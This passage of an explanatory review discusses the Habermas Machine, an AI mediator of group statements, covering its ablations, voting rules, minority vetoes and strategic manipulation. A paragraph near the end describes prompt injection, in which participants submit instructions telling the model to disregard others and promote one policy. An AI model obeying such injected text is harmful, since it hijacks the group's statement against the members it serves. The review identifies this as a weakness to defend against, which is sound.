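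These results are evidence against a large, consistent slant. They are weaker evidence against a small one, because the opinion shifts were small and a weak relationship between two small quantities is easy to miss. Measuring position on a yes-or-no line also misses which arguments a statement leaves out and whose vocabulary it adopts. The explainer calls this kind of analysis "pretty ad hoc", but agrees that ways of demonstrating neutrality would matter a great deal if governments or others used such a system where stakes were high or trust was low. It also predicts that the risk of manipulation will grow as models become more persuasive.

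Palomo Hernández questions what such checks could prove even if they were perfect. In the narrow sense, bias means inaccurate prediction or modelling, and a machine that reproduces a group's opinions exactly has none. In a broader sense, bias is any socially undesirable tendency, so a faithful summary of prejudiced opinions is still biased. The 2024 checks address only the narrow sense.

### Replications

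No published study up to early December 2026 appears to have repeated these experiments, either in another country or with a newer model. The replication reported in the 2024 paper was the virtual citizens' assembly, which the same team ran in the same country with the same system. The machine performed equally well with the assembly's representative sample, which reduces the concern that the results depended on who signs up for online studies. Tessler and colleagues say that particular subgroups still need separate evaluations.

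Later accounts sometimes make the evidence sound broader than it is. *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026), which dates the experiments to April and May 2023, describes all 5,734 participants as a representative sample of UK residents, but only the assembly was representative. The same paper discusses a German study in which 1,850 people judged the usefulness of AI for various deliberative tasks. They were less willing to join a deliberation if AI facilitated it, and sceptics of AI were especially reluctant. Participants saw no AI-written text, so the study neither confirms nor contradicts the British results. It does suggest that using AI to facilitate a public process could deter some of the people whose views are most needed.

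The questions and data from the 2024 experiments are public, and other researchers have begun to use them. *Algorithmic Approaches to Opinion Selection for Online Deliberation* (2026) compares methods for picking representative opinions and checks that comparison against 174 tables from the assembly, which record how group members voted on one another's opinions. Because it uses the votes to study a different question, it does not test the original findings.

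Related experiments have used newer models and different tasks. In *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation* (2026), groups of three divided money among charities while a model such as GPT-5 mini or Claude Haiku 4.5 joined their conversation. Average satisfaction was 4.5 with either of two facilitation styles and with no facilitation. *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making* (2026) had 414 people work in groups to choose the correct candidate, with the relevant facts scattered among each group's members. A model that facilitated the whole group was best at bringing those facts out, while models that helped members individually were better at turning limited knowledge into the right choice. In both experiments people talked to each other, and neither involved writing a joint statement on a political question.

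Later work challenges the finding about minorities most directly. For *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025), researchers collected 1,000 opinions from Americans on each of two questions, about tariffs and about how AI changes people's lives. They asked participants whether they considered their own view a minority one, then had several language models summarize all 1,000 opinions on each question. Every model represented the self-described minority less well than everyone else. The models had 200 times as many opinions to cover as the Habermas Machine usually does, and their summaries did not go through a simulated election or a round of critiques. Proportional weight for minorities may therefore depend on small groups or on the machine's procedure, and is not safe to expect from language models in general.

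## Tests of whether the statements are more than summaries

People might endorse the Habermas Machine's statements simply because it summarizes their opinions well. A summary reports what the members of a group said, and anyone can check it against the original opinions. A mediator's proposal is a forecast of what the members will accept, and the only way to check it is to ask them. It may include a position that none of them stated, which would be a mistake in a summary. In the session on compulsory voting, "most of us oppose compulsion, but one of us supports it" would have been a summary. The winning statement's call for non-coercive ways to raise turnout was a proposal, because nobody had suggested it.

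Both explanations predict that people will like the statements, so high endorsement can't separate them. Other evidence can:

| Test | If the machine only summarizes | If it mediates |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the forecast of members' votes | Endorsement stays about the same | Endorsement falls |
| Ask outsiders which text is the fairer summary | The text that members prefer wins here too | Members may prefer a text that is no fairer as a summary |
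| Look for content that nobody stated | It is rare, and members mark it down | It appears at times, and members accept it |
| Compare with a plain summary by an equally fluent model | Members like both equally | Members prefer the machine's statement |

### What the simulated election adds

An ablation removes part of a system to find out how much that part contributes. The Habermas Machine can be run without fine-tuning the model that writes the drafts, or without the simulated election that picks one of them. According to the online explainer *habermas machine*, the researchers compared four versions: the full machine, the fine-tuned model without the election, the original model with the election, and the original model alone. Tessler and colleagues collected the data from 1,692 people in 349 groups, who completed 1,047 rounds.

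In their 2026 essay, Tessler and colleagues conclude that the election contributed most to producing statements that groups endorsed highly. The essay gives no figures for how much it helped, and the 2024 article leaves them to its supplementary materials. Results from the system's 2022 predecessor give a rough idea. Bakker and colleagues found that people preferred its statements to those of contemporary prompted language models more than 70% of the time, and that it also outperformed a fine-tuned version without the final selection step.

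The comparison with the version that has no election is the best evidence that the machine does more than summarize. Both versions use the same writing model, with the same training, and work from the same opinions, so their drafts should be equally fluent. Whatever the election adds must come from predicting votes and using those predictions to choose among drafts, which summarizing does not require.

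But the reward model's forecasts could be accurate because it learned what nearly everyone likes in a text, such as clarity and a moderate tone, rather than what each person wants. Picking the clearest of 16 drafts would raise endorsement even if the model had learned nothing about the group's opinions. Researchers could check by giving the model one person's opinion and having it predict someone else's ranking. If its accuracy hardly dropped, it would be forecasting general taste. The article's main results don't include this test.

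The comparison in which the small reward model beat Gemini 1.5 Pro also tested forecasting, although Tessler and colleagues mention it so briefly in the 2024 article that it sounds like a test of writing. According to the explainer, the researchers asked Gemini directly for a ranking and, separately, measured the probability it assigned to the wording of each statement, given a person's opinion. The reward model outperformed Gemini with both methods, for individuals and for whole groups.

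The result supports the distinction between summary and mediation, because Gemini's fluency did not make it good at predicting acceptance. It doesn't show that people would have preferred the machine's statements to Gemini's, since nobody rated any statements Gemini wrote. Gemini 1.5 Pro also dates from 2024, so the comparison is a poor guide to current models.

*Generating Fair Consensus Statements with Social Choice on Token-Level MDPs* (2025) reports a test of a Habermas-style system in which electing a statement from a larger set of candidates brought no clear improvement. A small open model, Gemma 2 9B, wrote the statements, and the number of candidates ranged from 1 to 50. The score measures how improbable the winning statement looked from the viewpoint of the least satisfied member, so lower is better. It was 15.54 with one candidate, and so no real election, 19.61 with 20 candidates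 and 15.55 with 50. A second model, used as a check, gave 12.20, 13.37 and 12.82. However, the score covers only the least satisfied member, so the Schulze rule could please most of a group without improving it.

### Revisions that use the critiques

At the end of each round, participants preferred the revised statement to the first winner 64% to 68% of the time, depending on the cohort. They may have valued the revised statement more because they had worked on it, or because it came last. Tessler and colleagues therefore ran another experiment with 245 people in 50 groups. Everyone wrote critiques, then ranked new statements from two versions of the machine, only one of which had received the critiques. The groups ranked that version's statements higher, and the difference remained after the researchers controlled for statement length.

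So the machine does use the objections, and effort and order can't fully explain the result. But the experiment doesn't show whether the machine is mediating or only summarizing, because a summarizer would also do better with another paragraph of each person's views. A revision that won over its critics with something they had not asked for would be stronger evidence. The compulsory-voting session doesn't provide it, because its revisions were minor and the winning one came from the version of the machine that had no election.

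### What outside raters noticed

Tessler and colleagues asked 155 people who had not taken part to rate statements by the machine and by the human mediators on nine qualities. They used outsiders, who could judge the statements as writing, because group members judge a statement partly by whether it suits them. The outsiders rated the machine's statements as clearer, more logical, more informative, better at capturing the majority's view, and less likely to reflect the writer's own opinion. There was no significant difference in whether the statements were fair summaries, included the minority's view or were polarizing.

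When researchers test nine qualities, one may pass the usual 5% significance threshold by luck. A common correction divides the threshold by the number of tests, which gives about 0.6% here. Of the significant differences, only the one for clarity and information (p = 0.001) would pass. The article's one-page summary also reports that external judges rated the machine higher for "perceived fairness", but the detailed results support this only in the sense that the text seemed less like one person's opinion.

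These ratings fit the more modest explanation that the machine mainly writes more clearly, but they don't prove it, because outsiders can't tell which statement the members will accept. A mediator could choose a position that suits the group better without producing a fairer summary, and the ratings would look the same. The advantage in capturing the majority's view, if real, is also what one would expect from a system that selects drafts by counting predicted votes.

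Length also complicates the comparison. The machine's statements averaged 126 words and the mediators' 105, even though the researchers had revised their instructions over several pilot tests to get the mediators to write more. Length affected participants' rankings, endorsements and quality ratings. Participants still endorsed the machine's statements more after the researchers controlled for length. The researchers make no such claim in the main text about the quality ratings or the rankings, which produced the 56% preference, so Data Phoenix's report that the margin itself held goes further than the article does. Controlling for length also doesn't control for clarity, and people may agree more readily with a well-written version of the same position.

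### Why a middle position doesn't show invention

Tessler and colleagues found that 96% of group statements fell between their group's most extreme opinions on the embedding line from agreement to disagreement.

If a group statement were a sixth opinion drawn at random from the same population as the five members' opinions, it would be the highest of the six one time in six and the lowest one time in six, so it would fall within the members' range about 67% of the time. The machine's statements fall within it 96% of the time, so they tend towards the middle.

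Many other kinds of text would do so too. A faithful summary of both sides lands in the middle, and so does a remark that the question is difficult. If a machine ignored the opinions and always wrote something neutral, its statements would fall within the range whenever a group had members on both sides, and about 77% of rounds began with some disagreement. The measure can't detect invention, because it reduces an embedding of 768 numbers to one number. For example, encouraging turnout without fines is a new idea on compulsory voting, but on a line from "compulsory" to "not compulsory" it sits close to an ordinary opinion against compulsion.

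A better test would trace each part of a statement to its source. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (Zaghouani, 2026) proposes knockout regeneration, which removes one person's contribution, generates the clause again and checks whether it changes. If the clause remains no matter which single contribution is removed, either several people supplied the idea or none did, and searching the contributions for similar wording could help tell which. The design still needs to be tested in an experiment. It could show that an idea came from the machine, but the members would still have to decide whether the idea was good.

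### How vague text wins approval

The endorsement question asks people whether they personally agree with a statement. If the statement reads "some of us worry about the cost", a member without that worry can still agree that it is true. Tessler and colleagues accept that people may endorse a group statement because they think it reflects a fair process, not because it fully matches their view. A high rating may therefore mean that the statement is an accurate summary, an acceptable proposal or a fair result.

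In about two thirds of rounds, participants also said that the final group statement expressed their current view better than the opinion they had first written. This is harder to explain by politeness, since they had to prefer the group's text to their own. But they may have preferred it because it was better written or because it left out a detail they had come to doubt.

Leaving out details is the easiest way to gain approval. Suppose that a group discusses the minimum wage, and the machine has these three drafts:

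- **A:** "The minimum wage should be fair."
- **B:** "Raise the minimum wage to $15."
- **C:** "Raise the minimum wage to $15 over three years, because workers cannot afford basic necessities, and give tax breaks to small businesses that cannot absorb the cost."

Ravi, Gokhale and colleagues (2026), in *Agora*, use a rubric that scores such statements without regard to their popularity. Validity (V) is 1 for a genuine policy statement and 0 for nonsense. Specificity (S) runs from 0 to 3, justification (J) from 0 to 2, and acknowledgement of other perspectives (P) is 0 or 1. The overall quality is

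Q = V × (S/3 + J/2 + P) / 3.

Applied to the three drafts, the rubric gives:

| Draft | V | S | J | P | Quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 1 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0.22 |
| C | 1 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 1 |

Now suppose that all five members agree with A, but only three like C, because a fourth thinks $15 is too low and a fifth opposes any rise. If the machine maximized the number of people who agree, it would choose A, which settles nothing. In an election between the two, C would win 3–2 because its three supporters would rank it first. Rankings therefore keep empty statements from winning as long as a majority wants the same specific thing.

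In a large group, that majority is harder to find. Draft C specifies a wage, a timetable and help for small businesses. If 75% of people accept each of these, and their views on the three are unrelated, only 0.75 × 0.75 × 0.75, or about 42%, accept all three. If everyone else prefers A, then A now wins the election as well. Tessler and colleagues warn in their 2026 essay that simply extending the procedure to large groups and optimizing for endorsement might produce "short, bland statements". They add that the machine's statements were informative in small groups but may not be in larger, more diverse ones.

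*Agora* offers some evidence that the danger comes from aiming for approval and not only from the machine, because people with that aim behaved the same way. In the experiment, 44 university students drafted policies on the minimum wage and on hiring domestic or foreign workers. A language model predicted how much 90 interviewed people would support each draft, and the most popular proposals earned a $50 bonus. Some students could listen to the interviewees' reasons, while the others saw only how support was distributed.

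Both sets of students raised predicted support from about 50% to between 70% and 75%. Those who could hear the reasons wrote statements that scored higher on the rubric, averaging 0.46 against 0.35, though the difference was just short of statistical significance (p = 0.053). Their clearest advantage was in acknowledging other perspectives, while both groups' statements were about equally specific. One student who saw only the numbers described adding words to "mask the meaning" of a statement to keep it neutral. Extra length can therefore hide a lack of content, which matters for a machine whose statements were longer than its rivals'. The study was small and a model estimated the support, but Ravi and colleagues found that statements of different quality could be equally popular.

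### Comparisons with plain summaries from current models

The most direct test would compare a mediation system with a recent model that simply reads all the opinions and writes one statement. *Habermolt* (Low, Duys and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to this. Habermolt is a public platform on which AI agents deliberate for their users. The agents write and rank candidate statements, and the platform uses the Schulze rule to pick the winner. The researchers compared this procedure with nine others, including single calls to a language model, on ten deliberations.

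Two language models, GPT-5.4 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, judged the statements. For representativeness, they decided which statement better fitted each agent's opinion and profile: the method's, or one from a single call with a basic prompt. The score is the share of clear decisions that the method won, so the basic prompt scores 0.50 by definition. Actionability runs from 1 (a pure principle) to 5 (a drafted policy). Each pair below gives GPT's score and then Claude's.

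| Method | Representativeness | Actionability |
|---|---|---|
| Single call, basic prompt | 0.50, 0.50 | 1.8, 1.4 |
| Single call, told to be specific | 0.26, 0.87 | 3.9, 2.9 |
| Agents write and rank statements | 0.62, 0.93 | 2.2, 1.5 |
| One model writes 15 drafts, agents rank them | 0.24, 0.36 | 2.3, 1.8 |

The platform's own procedure beat the basic single call on representativeness, which suggests that writing and voting can add something to a one-step synthesis. But its statements were still vague. A score of 2 means that a statement gives a general direction without specifics, such as a call for AI systems to be transparent. Adding one sentence of instruction increased actionability far more than any election did.

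Low and colleagues conclude that representativeness and actionability trade off, because a statement that names an actor or a deadline will lose some supporters. Their results on the size of this loss differ by judge. The specific statement lost about three quarters of its comparisons with the basic one when GPT was the judge, but won 87% of them when Claude was, almost as many as the platform's procedure won.

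The method in the last row of the table is the closest to the Habermas Machine's design, since one model writes all the drafts and simulated members rank them. It lost to the basic single call according to both judges. This shows that adding an election to a capable model is not enough to beat a plain synthesis. The result doesn't contradict the 2024 ablations, because the Habermas Machine predicts votes with a model trained on human rankings, and the prompt for these 15 drafts asked for statements that would appeal to different coalitions.

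No people judged the Habermolt statements, and language models are weak substitutes for human judges. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* compared 4,500 people's ratings of 750 AI-written summaries with language models' ratings of the same summaries. The correlation between the two never exceeded 0.4, where 1 would be perfect agreement. A small model trained on the human ratings reached about 0.48.

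The researchers used this trained judge to score summaries by 18 models. Overall quality varied little, from 0.55 to 0.62 on a scale from 0 to 1, and it stopped improving once a model had about 100 opinions. The gap in representation between self-described minorities and everyone else was as large as 0.08 on the tariff question and about 0.02 on the AI question, compared with 0.001 to 0.002 for randomly chosen sets of people. The summaries also neglected people with unusual reasons for their views, such as someone who favoured tariffs because they start conversations about race. This group hardly overlapped with the self-described minorities, so a check that protects one group could easily miss the other.

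Zaghouani proposes a way to measure such omissions directly. For each important critique, the method finds the most similar clause in the statement, subtracts the similarity from 1 and multiplies the result by the critique's importance. The total is the statement's erasure score. For example, two critiques that each have an importance of 1, with similarities of 0.9 and 0.3, add 0.1 and 0.7 to the score. The score would rise if the machine dropped a critique, but repeating a complaint could lower it even if the statement conceded nothing.

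As of early December 2026, no published experiment appears to have asked members of a group to choose between the Habermas Machine's statement and a plain summary of the same opinions by a current model. Such an experiment would need statements of equal length, participants who don't know which system wrote each one, and a separate score for specificity so that neither system could win by being vague.

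## Choosing among statements: protecting minorities and resisting false reports

The simulated election is what most clearly separates the Habermas Machine from a summarizer, so the machine's claim to fairness depends heavily on how that election turns ballots into a winner. Two rules can pick different statements from the same drafts and the same ballots. Suppose that five people rank three statements:

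| Number of people | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | A | B | C |
| 2 | C | B | A |

A beats both B and C by 3–2, so the Schulze rule picks A, even though two of the five people rank it last. Nobody ranks B last, so B looks like the better answer if common ground means what a divided group can jointly accept.

Chooi and colleagues argue that the Schulze rule is inherently majoritarian, because a statement can win through narrow head-to-head victories however much the losing voters dislike it. The rule also meets the mutual majority criterion, which means that if more than half of the voters rank some set of statements above all the rest, the winner comes from that set. A bare majority that agrees on a statement can therefore choose the winner. The weight that minorities had in the 2024 statements was an average, so it doesn't guarantee them influence in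 any particular group.

### The proportional veto core

Chooi and colleagues propose a standard that Hervé Moulin, an economist, introduced in 1981. It gives every coalition the power to block some options, in proportion to the coalition's size. Take n people and m options. A coalition T blocks option a if there is a set S of options such that every member of T prefers everything in S to a, and

|S| / m > 1 − |T| / n.

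The proportional veto core contains the statements that no coalition can block. For example, a coalition of 30% of the people can block a statement if its members all prefer the same set of more than 70% of the statements to it. A larger coalition needs to agree on fewer statements.

In the five-person example, the calculation goes like this:

| Statement | Coalition | What the coalition prefers to it | Share it must exceed | Result |
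|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | The two | B and C, or 2/3 | 1 − 2/5 = 3/5 | The two block A |
| C | The three | A and B, or 2/3 | 1 − 3/5 = 2/5 | The three block C |
| B | The three | A, or 1/3 | 2/5 | They fall short |
| B | The two | C, or 1/3 | 3/5 | They fall short |

A coalition drawn from both camps can't agree on anything better than B, so only B survives.

How much protection this gives depends on the number of options. A lone dissenter in a group of five can block a statement only if they prefer more than 4/5 of the options to it. With three statements, they can't block any, because even their least favorite has only 2/3 of the options above it. With the 16 drafts of a simulated election, they could block any of their bottom three, since each has at least 13/16 of the drafts above it. With the four finalists that people actually see, they again can't block any, because at most 3/4 of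 the options rank above a statement. Lone dissenters would therefore benefit from changing the rule inside the simulated election, but not from changing it only in the vote among people.

*Regularizing the Veto Core* (2026) notes that the core is also Pareto-efficient, meaning that it never contains an option if everyone prefers another. The Schulze rule has this property too, but it treats minorities differently. Researchers have applied the core to choosing sites for wind farms and to managing spent nuclear fuel.

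*Regularizing the Veto Core* describes a family of rules that fall between majority rule and minority protection. They weight each option by the number of voters who rank it among their top k. In the five-person example with k = 1, A has a weight of 3/5, B has 0 and C has 2/5. The two minority voters can no longer block A, because B and C together weigh only 2/5, and A wins. With k = 2, the weights are 0.3, 0.5 and 0.2, and B wins. Someone has to set k, and no theorem establishes which value is fair.

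### When the supply of statements is unlimited

A language model can always write another draft, so "70% of the statements" has no obvious meaning. Chooi and colleagues replace the count with a probability. Let μ(S) be the chance that the model's next draft belongs to the set S. A coalition T then blocks a statement if its members all prefer everything in S to it and

μ(S) > 1 − |T| / n + ε.

The small number ε makes blocking harder. Without it, every statement can be blocked. If everyone prefers statement 2 to statement 1, statement 3 to statement 2, and so on without end, the whole group blocks each one. With ε, at least a share ε of the model's drafts always survives. To see why, suppose each person in turn strikes out their least favourite (1 − ε)/n of the remaining drafts, measured by the model's original probabilities. When all n people have finished, ε of the probability is left. Any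 statement that a coalition could have blocked is gone, because the coalition's members would have struck it out.

A statement's critical ε is the smallest slack at which it survives, and it measures how far the statement is from being common ground. In the example, the critical ε is 0 for B, about 0.07 (2/3 − 3/5) for A, and about 0.27 for C.

To find a good statement, the model writes a batch of drafts, and one randomly chosen person after another removes the draft they like least until only one is left. Chooi and colleagues prove that the number of drafts needed is of order 1/ε², apart from a logarithmic factor, and that no procedure can always succeed with substantially fewer. Halving the slack ε therefore takes about four times as many drafts. The number needed doesn't depend on the size of the population, which makes it easier to use such a rule with a whole country.

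Writing an acceptable statement takes far fewer drafts than identifying one. With a slack of 0.1 and a 5% risk of failure, 30 drafts are enough to include a statement from the core, but the proof's formula requires about 10,800 to pick it out. The proof that this number can't be reduced much uses two statements, each preferred by half the population, where the model writes one slightly more often than the other. Finding out which one it writes more often is like detecting a slightly biased coin, which takes many tosses. These are worst-case figures, and real groups are probably easier. But with the Habermas Machine's 16 drafts and the same 5% risk, the proofs guarantee that the batch includes a statement from the core only if the slack is at least about 0.19. They don't guarantee at any slack that the procedure will pick that statement out.

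### Tests on simulated voters

Chooi and colleagues tested the rules on simulated voters for six topics, including abortion, healthcare and policing. A language model, GPT-5 mini, played 100 invented people with detailed biographies. It wrote one statement for each person, then ranked all 100 statements from each person's point of view. The researchers gave each voting rule only 20 voters and 20 statements, then calculated the winning statement's critical ε using all 100 voters and all 100 statements.

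A rule that always picks from the core of its input performed almost perfectly, with an average critical ε of 0.0005 across the six topics. The Borda count, which awards points by rank, averaged 0.003, and the Schulze rule averaged 0.005. Plurality voting, which counts only first choices, averaged 0.034, worse than picking a statement at random (0.018).

The Schulze rule was about ten times worse than the veto rule, but its winners were still very close to the core. Even on abortion, its average was 0.011, far below the 0.07 of statement A in the five-person example. When there are many statements covering a full range of views, the one that beats the others head to head is usually moderate. Chooi and colleagues' objection is mathematically correct, but these results suggest that it matters most when there are few options and the group splits into two camps. This can easily happen when groups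 of five choose among four finalists.

The researchers also asked a GPT model to write its own common-ground statement, giving it different amounts of information about the 20 voters. They then repeated the test with conservative voters only.

| Method | Mixed voters, six-topic average | Conservatives, six-topic average | Conservatives, abortion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Veto rule | 0.0005 | 0.0004 | 0.001 |
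| Model told only the topic | 0.010 | 0.073 | 0.278 |
| Model given 20 statements | 0.013 | 0.061 | 0.231 |
| Model given statements and rankings | 0.005 | 0.049 | 0.198 |
| Model given voters' biographies | 0.006 | 0.022 | 0.107 |
| Random statement | 0.018 | 0.075 | 0.175 |

With mixed voters, the model did fairly well even when it knew nothing about them, so a generic compromise can be mistaken for common ground when the group resembles the general population. With conservative voters, the generic compromise failed. On abortion, the model did worse than a random statement even when given every ranking, and it did better than random only when given the biographies. Chooi and colleagues had expected something like this, reasoning that developers train language models to suit the general public.

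A model simulated all the voters, so the figures are weak evidence of how often real conservatives would object. The comparison between methods is more informative because all the methods used the same voters. It supports using explicit voting over a model's estimate of what a group can accept.

### Who supplies the statements

In the veto core, a coalition's power to block a statement depends on how often the model writes alternatives the coalition prefers, so whoever controls the model can change the result without changing anyone's vote. If the five people from the earlier example keep the same opinions, but the model writes A half of the time, B 20% of the time and C 30% of the time, A wins again. The two who dislike A prefer B and C, but these make up only half of the drafts, and the two need 3/5 to block A. The other three can block B because they prefer A, which alone makes up more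 than 2/5 of the drafts.

*Generating Fair Consensus Statements with Social Choice on Token-Level MDPs* calls this kind of influence agenda control, and objects that when a model is told to be fair, people can't see the trade-offs it makes. The paper instead builds fairness into the writing process. A separate language model represents each member and scores every possible next word, and the system searches for the text that is best for the least satisfied member.

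Chooi and colleagues think the choice of statement should depend on how often the model produces each kind of draft. They imagine a model that writes a neutral summary 99 times and insults a minority once. If voters see the neutral drafts as interchangeable, the Schulze rule treats them as one candidate, and the insulting draft wins even if only a slight majority prefers it. Under the veto core, any minority larger than 1% of the group can block that draft, because the minority's members prefer the other 99%. The Habermas Machine's designers chose the Schulze rule because it ignores repetition. This protects a group from a model that keeps rewording the same statement, but it gives up the veto core's protection against rare offensive drafts.

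If repetition counts, the group needs a supply of drafts that its members regard as fair. One suggestion is to use a base model, a language model that developers haven't yet trained to act as an assistant, since such models seem to be more politically moderate. Another is to pick members at random and have the model write from each one's point of view. Tessler and colleagues say in their 2026 essay that the drafts should ideally mirror the mix of opinions in the group, but the 2024 machine had no mechanism for this. This gap matters because every model tested in *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* represented self-described minorities less well than other people.

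Participants could also supply the statements. On Habermolt, Low and colleagues' platform, a person's AI agent can read all the opinions and add a candidate statement when it judges that an important position is missing. A single model then no longer controls which statements are considered, but organized participants can add many candidates. Under a rule based on shares of the candidate statements, each one they add would increase their blocking power.

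### Several statements instead of one

A group that can't agree on a position may still accept a fair account of its disagreement. *Generative Social Choice* (Fish, Gölz and colleagues, 2023) introduces a method that returns a slate of statements, each representing part of the group. If the five people above could have two statements, the slate would be A and C, which would give everyone their first choice and leave out the compromise, B.

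The method relies on two kinds of question, which the researchers call queries and put to a language model:

- A discriminative query takes one person and one statement and predicts how highly the person would rate it. The Habermas Machine's reward model does a similar job.
- A generative query takes a set of people and a number r, and asks for the statement with the highest possible r-th best rating among them. If r is the whole set, the answer is a lowest common denominator. If r is 1, it is a statement tailored to one person.

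Suppose 100 people are to get a slate of five statements. The method generates a statement that some group of 20 would rate as highly as possible, adds it to the slate, and sets aside the 20 people who like it most. It then repeats these steps with the remaining people, starting with 80, until the slate has five statements.

Fish and colleagues prove that the slate satisfies balanced justified representation. For n people and k statements, this means that each person can be matched to a statement on the slate, with about n/k people per statement, in a way that rules out a certain kind of disagreement. No group of at least n/k people would all rate some other statement θ or higher while all rating the statement they were matched to below θ. The guarantee covers every statement that anyone could write, not only the existing drafts, but it assumes that the model answers both kinds of query perfectly.

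The generative query requires both identifying people with similar outlooks and writing a statement for them. In practice, the model could write a good statement for such a group but was poor at identifying its members. When asked to cover a large group, it tended to write bland statements. The researchers therefore generated drafts from several subsets of participants, some chosen by a separate procedure for finding like-minded people, and used predicted ratings to pick the best draft.

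In a later version of the paper, which used survey data on abortion, the model's predictions put pairs of ratings in the right order 86.7% of the time. The figure was 83.3% for pairs in which two people rated the same statement. A model based only on each statement's general popularity could not do this, so the predictions captured something about the individuals. The model had more information than the Habermas Machine does, including each person's ratings of four other statements and the reasons for them.

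For their first pilot, in November 2023, Fish and colleagues asked 100 US residents open questions about how far chatbots should adapt to individual users. The method reduced their answers to five statements, each with a rule, a reason and an example. A new sample of 100 people then rated the statements. The researchers matched 20 people to each statement to maximize the ratings, and 75 of the 100 said that their assigned statement captured their view "perfectly", while 18 said "mostly".

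The task behind those impressive numbers may have been easy. The statements repeatedly mentioned privacy and users' control over their data, so many people could probably have been content with more than one of them. In the later study on abortion, a harder case, the method did slightly better than a baseline slate. People rated their assigned statement 5.31 on average on a scale from 0 to 6, against 5.15 for the baseline. The largest group with a complaint of the kind described above had five members for the method's slate and nine for the baseline. A group of 20 would have broken the guarantee.

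In a sequel that shares the title *Generative Social Choice*, Boehmer, Fish and Procaccia (2025) drop the assumption that the model answers perfectly. Their guarantee weakens gradually as the model's errors grow, and the procedure can be run without knowing how large the errors are. They also replace the fixed number of statements with a limit on total length, such as 100 words, so that a tenth of the people are entitled to about a tenth of the text. Their system, PROSE, produced slates that were more proportional and satisfied users better than those of four simpler methods, on four datasets drawn from drug reviews and a Polis consultation about improving a city.

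A slate protects minorities without requiring anyone to give anything up. A council can use it to learn what its residents think, but if the council must adopt one policy, somebody still has to find B.

### Why honest ballots can't be taken for granted

All of these rules rely on what people report, and people sometimes gain by reporting something false. The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, from the 1970s, shows that this problem is close to universal. It applies to any rule that picks a single winner from everyone's rankings without using chance and that can elect at least three different options. Unless such a rule is a dictatorship, in which one person's first choice always wins, a voter can sometimes get a better result by misreporting their ranking.

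Voters can also gain by misreporting their preferences under the Schulze rule. In the earlier example of seven people whose majorities formed a cycle, three ranked A>B>C, two ranked B>C>A and two ranked C>A>B, and the rule elected A. A was the last choice of the two who ranked B>C>A. If both of them instead report C>B>A, C beats both A and B by 4–3 and wins, so they get their second choice. If only one of them lies, A and C tie.

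Giving minorities a veto doesn't solve this. Suppose Ana and Ben each strike out one of three statements, with Ana going first. Ana ranks them A>B>C and Ben ranks them B>A>C. If Ana honestly strikes out C, Ben strikes out A, and B wins. But if Ana strikes out B, Ben has to strike out C, which they both rank last, and A wins. *Where Should Society Draw the Line?* (2026), which studies several versions of the veto core, assumes voters are truthful and leaves their incentives to future work.

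The theorem has exceptions when preferences have a special shape. One is the median rule from the speed-limit example, which also works for numerical ratings, as Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024) point out in *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*. Written statements rarely fall along a single scale like this. A statement about a road might combine its speed limit, the cost of enforcing it and an exemption for ambulances, and residents may weigh these differently.

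To manipulate the result, the two voters in the seven-person example need to know roughly how the others will vote and how the rule works. Conitzer and colleagues note that voters who lack such information may have less incentive to manipulate, but they compare relying on this to relying on obscurity for computer security. Participants in the Habermas Machine experiments wrote and voted privately, which would have made manipulation hard to plan, but people in a village or a parliament often know their neighbours' positions well.

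### How exaggeration could steer the machine

The reward model fills in the simulated ballots from people's written opinions, so a person would cast a false ballot by writing a false opinion. If the two people who rank B>C>A write as though they strongly supported C, the model may predict C>B>A for both, and C would then win as it did above.

A written opinion can have more influence than a ballot, because the generative model also reads it when drafting statements. Bakker and colleagues found that people agreed less with the 2022 system's statements when it had not received their opinions, though they rated the statements' quality about as highly. Submitting an opinion therefore moves the statement towards the writer's view, and submitting a stronger one might move it further.

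If four residents want a speed limit of 40 and one wants 30, the average is 38. The fifth resident can lower the average to 34 by claiming to want 10, but the median stays at 40. The group statements in the 2024 experiments resembled weighted mixtures of the members' opinions, so they look more like an average than a median. *Democratic AI is Possible* (2024), which assesses the machine as part of a wider framework for democratic decisions about AI, warns that a very extreme opinion might have more influence than others. It also says the machine is vulnerable to groups that coordinate biased opinions.

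But exaggeration can backfire. The real participants still rank the four finalists, and a draft that leans too far towards one member may lose. In the simulated election, if someone who would happily accept a compromise writes as though they would reject it, the reward model will predict a low rank for the compromise, and it may lose to something the writer likes even less. The critique stage gives the others a chance to object, but it also gives the exaggerator a second chance to exaggerate. No theorem establishes which of these effects is larger, and the answer depends on the models.

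Some participants may write instructions to the model instead of opinions. *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (2026) lists texts designed to hijack a consensus statement, including instructions to disregard everyone else and promote a particular policy, or to insist that no consensus is possible. This attack, known as prompt injection, doesn't depend on the voting rule. Fish and colleagues say that their method needs hardening against it before anyone uses the method for important decisions.

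False reports could also corrupt a reward model during training. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) examines two methods for training models on the preferences of people who disagree, and proves that under both, participants can sometimes gain by misreporting their preferences. Under one of them, a single strategic participant can in the worst case ruin the result for everyone. The Habermas Machine was trained differently and drew on more than 2,000 people, so these findings don't apply to it directly.

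### Remedies and the missing experiment

Tessler and colleagues concede in their 2026 essay that the machine assumes people give sincere opinions. They add that people might learn to manipulate it through repeated use, even without understanding how it works. For further research, they propose attacking the system to find its weaknesses, developing ways to detect insincere opinions, designing procedures that reward honesty, and perhaps using a voting rule designed with some strategic behaviour in mind.

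Detecting insincerity is harder for opinions than for facts. *Incentive-Aligned Multi-Source LLM Summaries* (2025) presents a mechanism that compares sources with one another and leaves unreliable ones out of the summary, so that sources do best by being truthful. This makes sense when several sources describe the same event. If a system treated opinions this way, it might mistake a sincere person with an unusual view for a liar, and so silence the minorities that the veto core is meant to protect.

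Openness can also make manipulation easier. If participants could correct the reward model's predictions, as Tessler and colleagues propose, a dishonest person could edit their simulated ballot directly instead of guessing what the model would predict from an essay.

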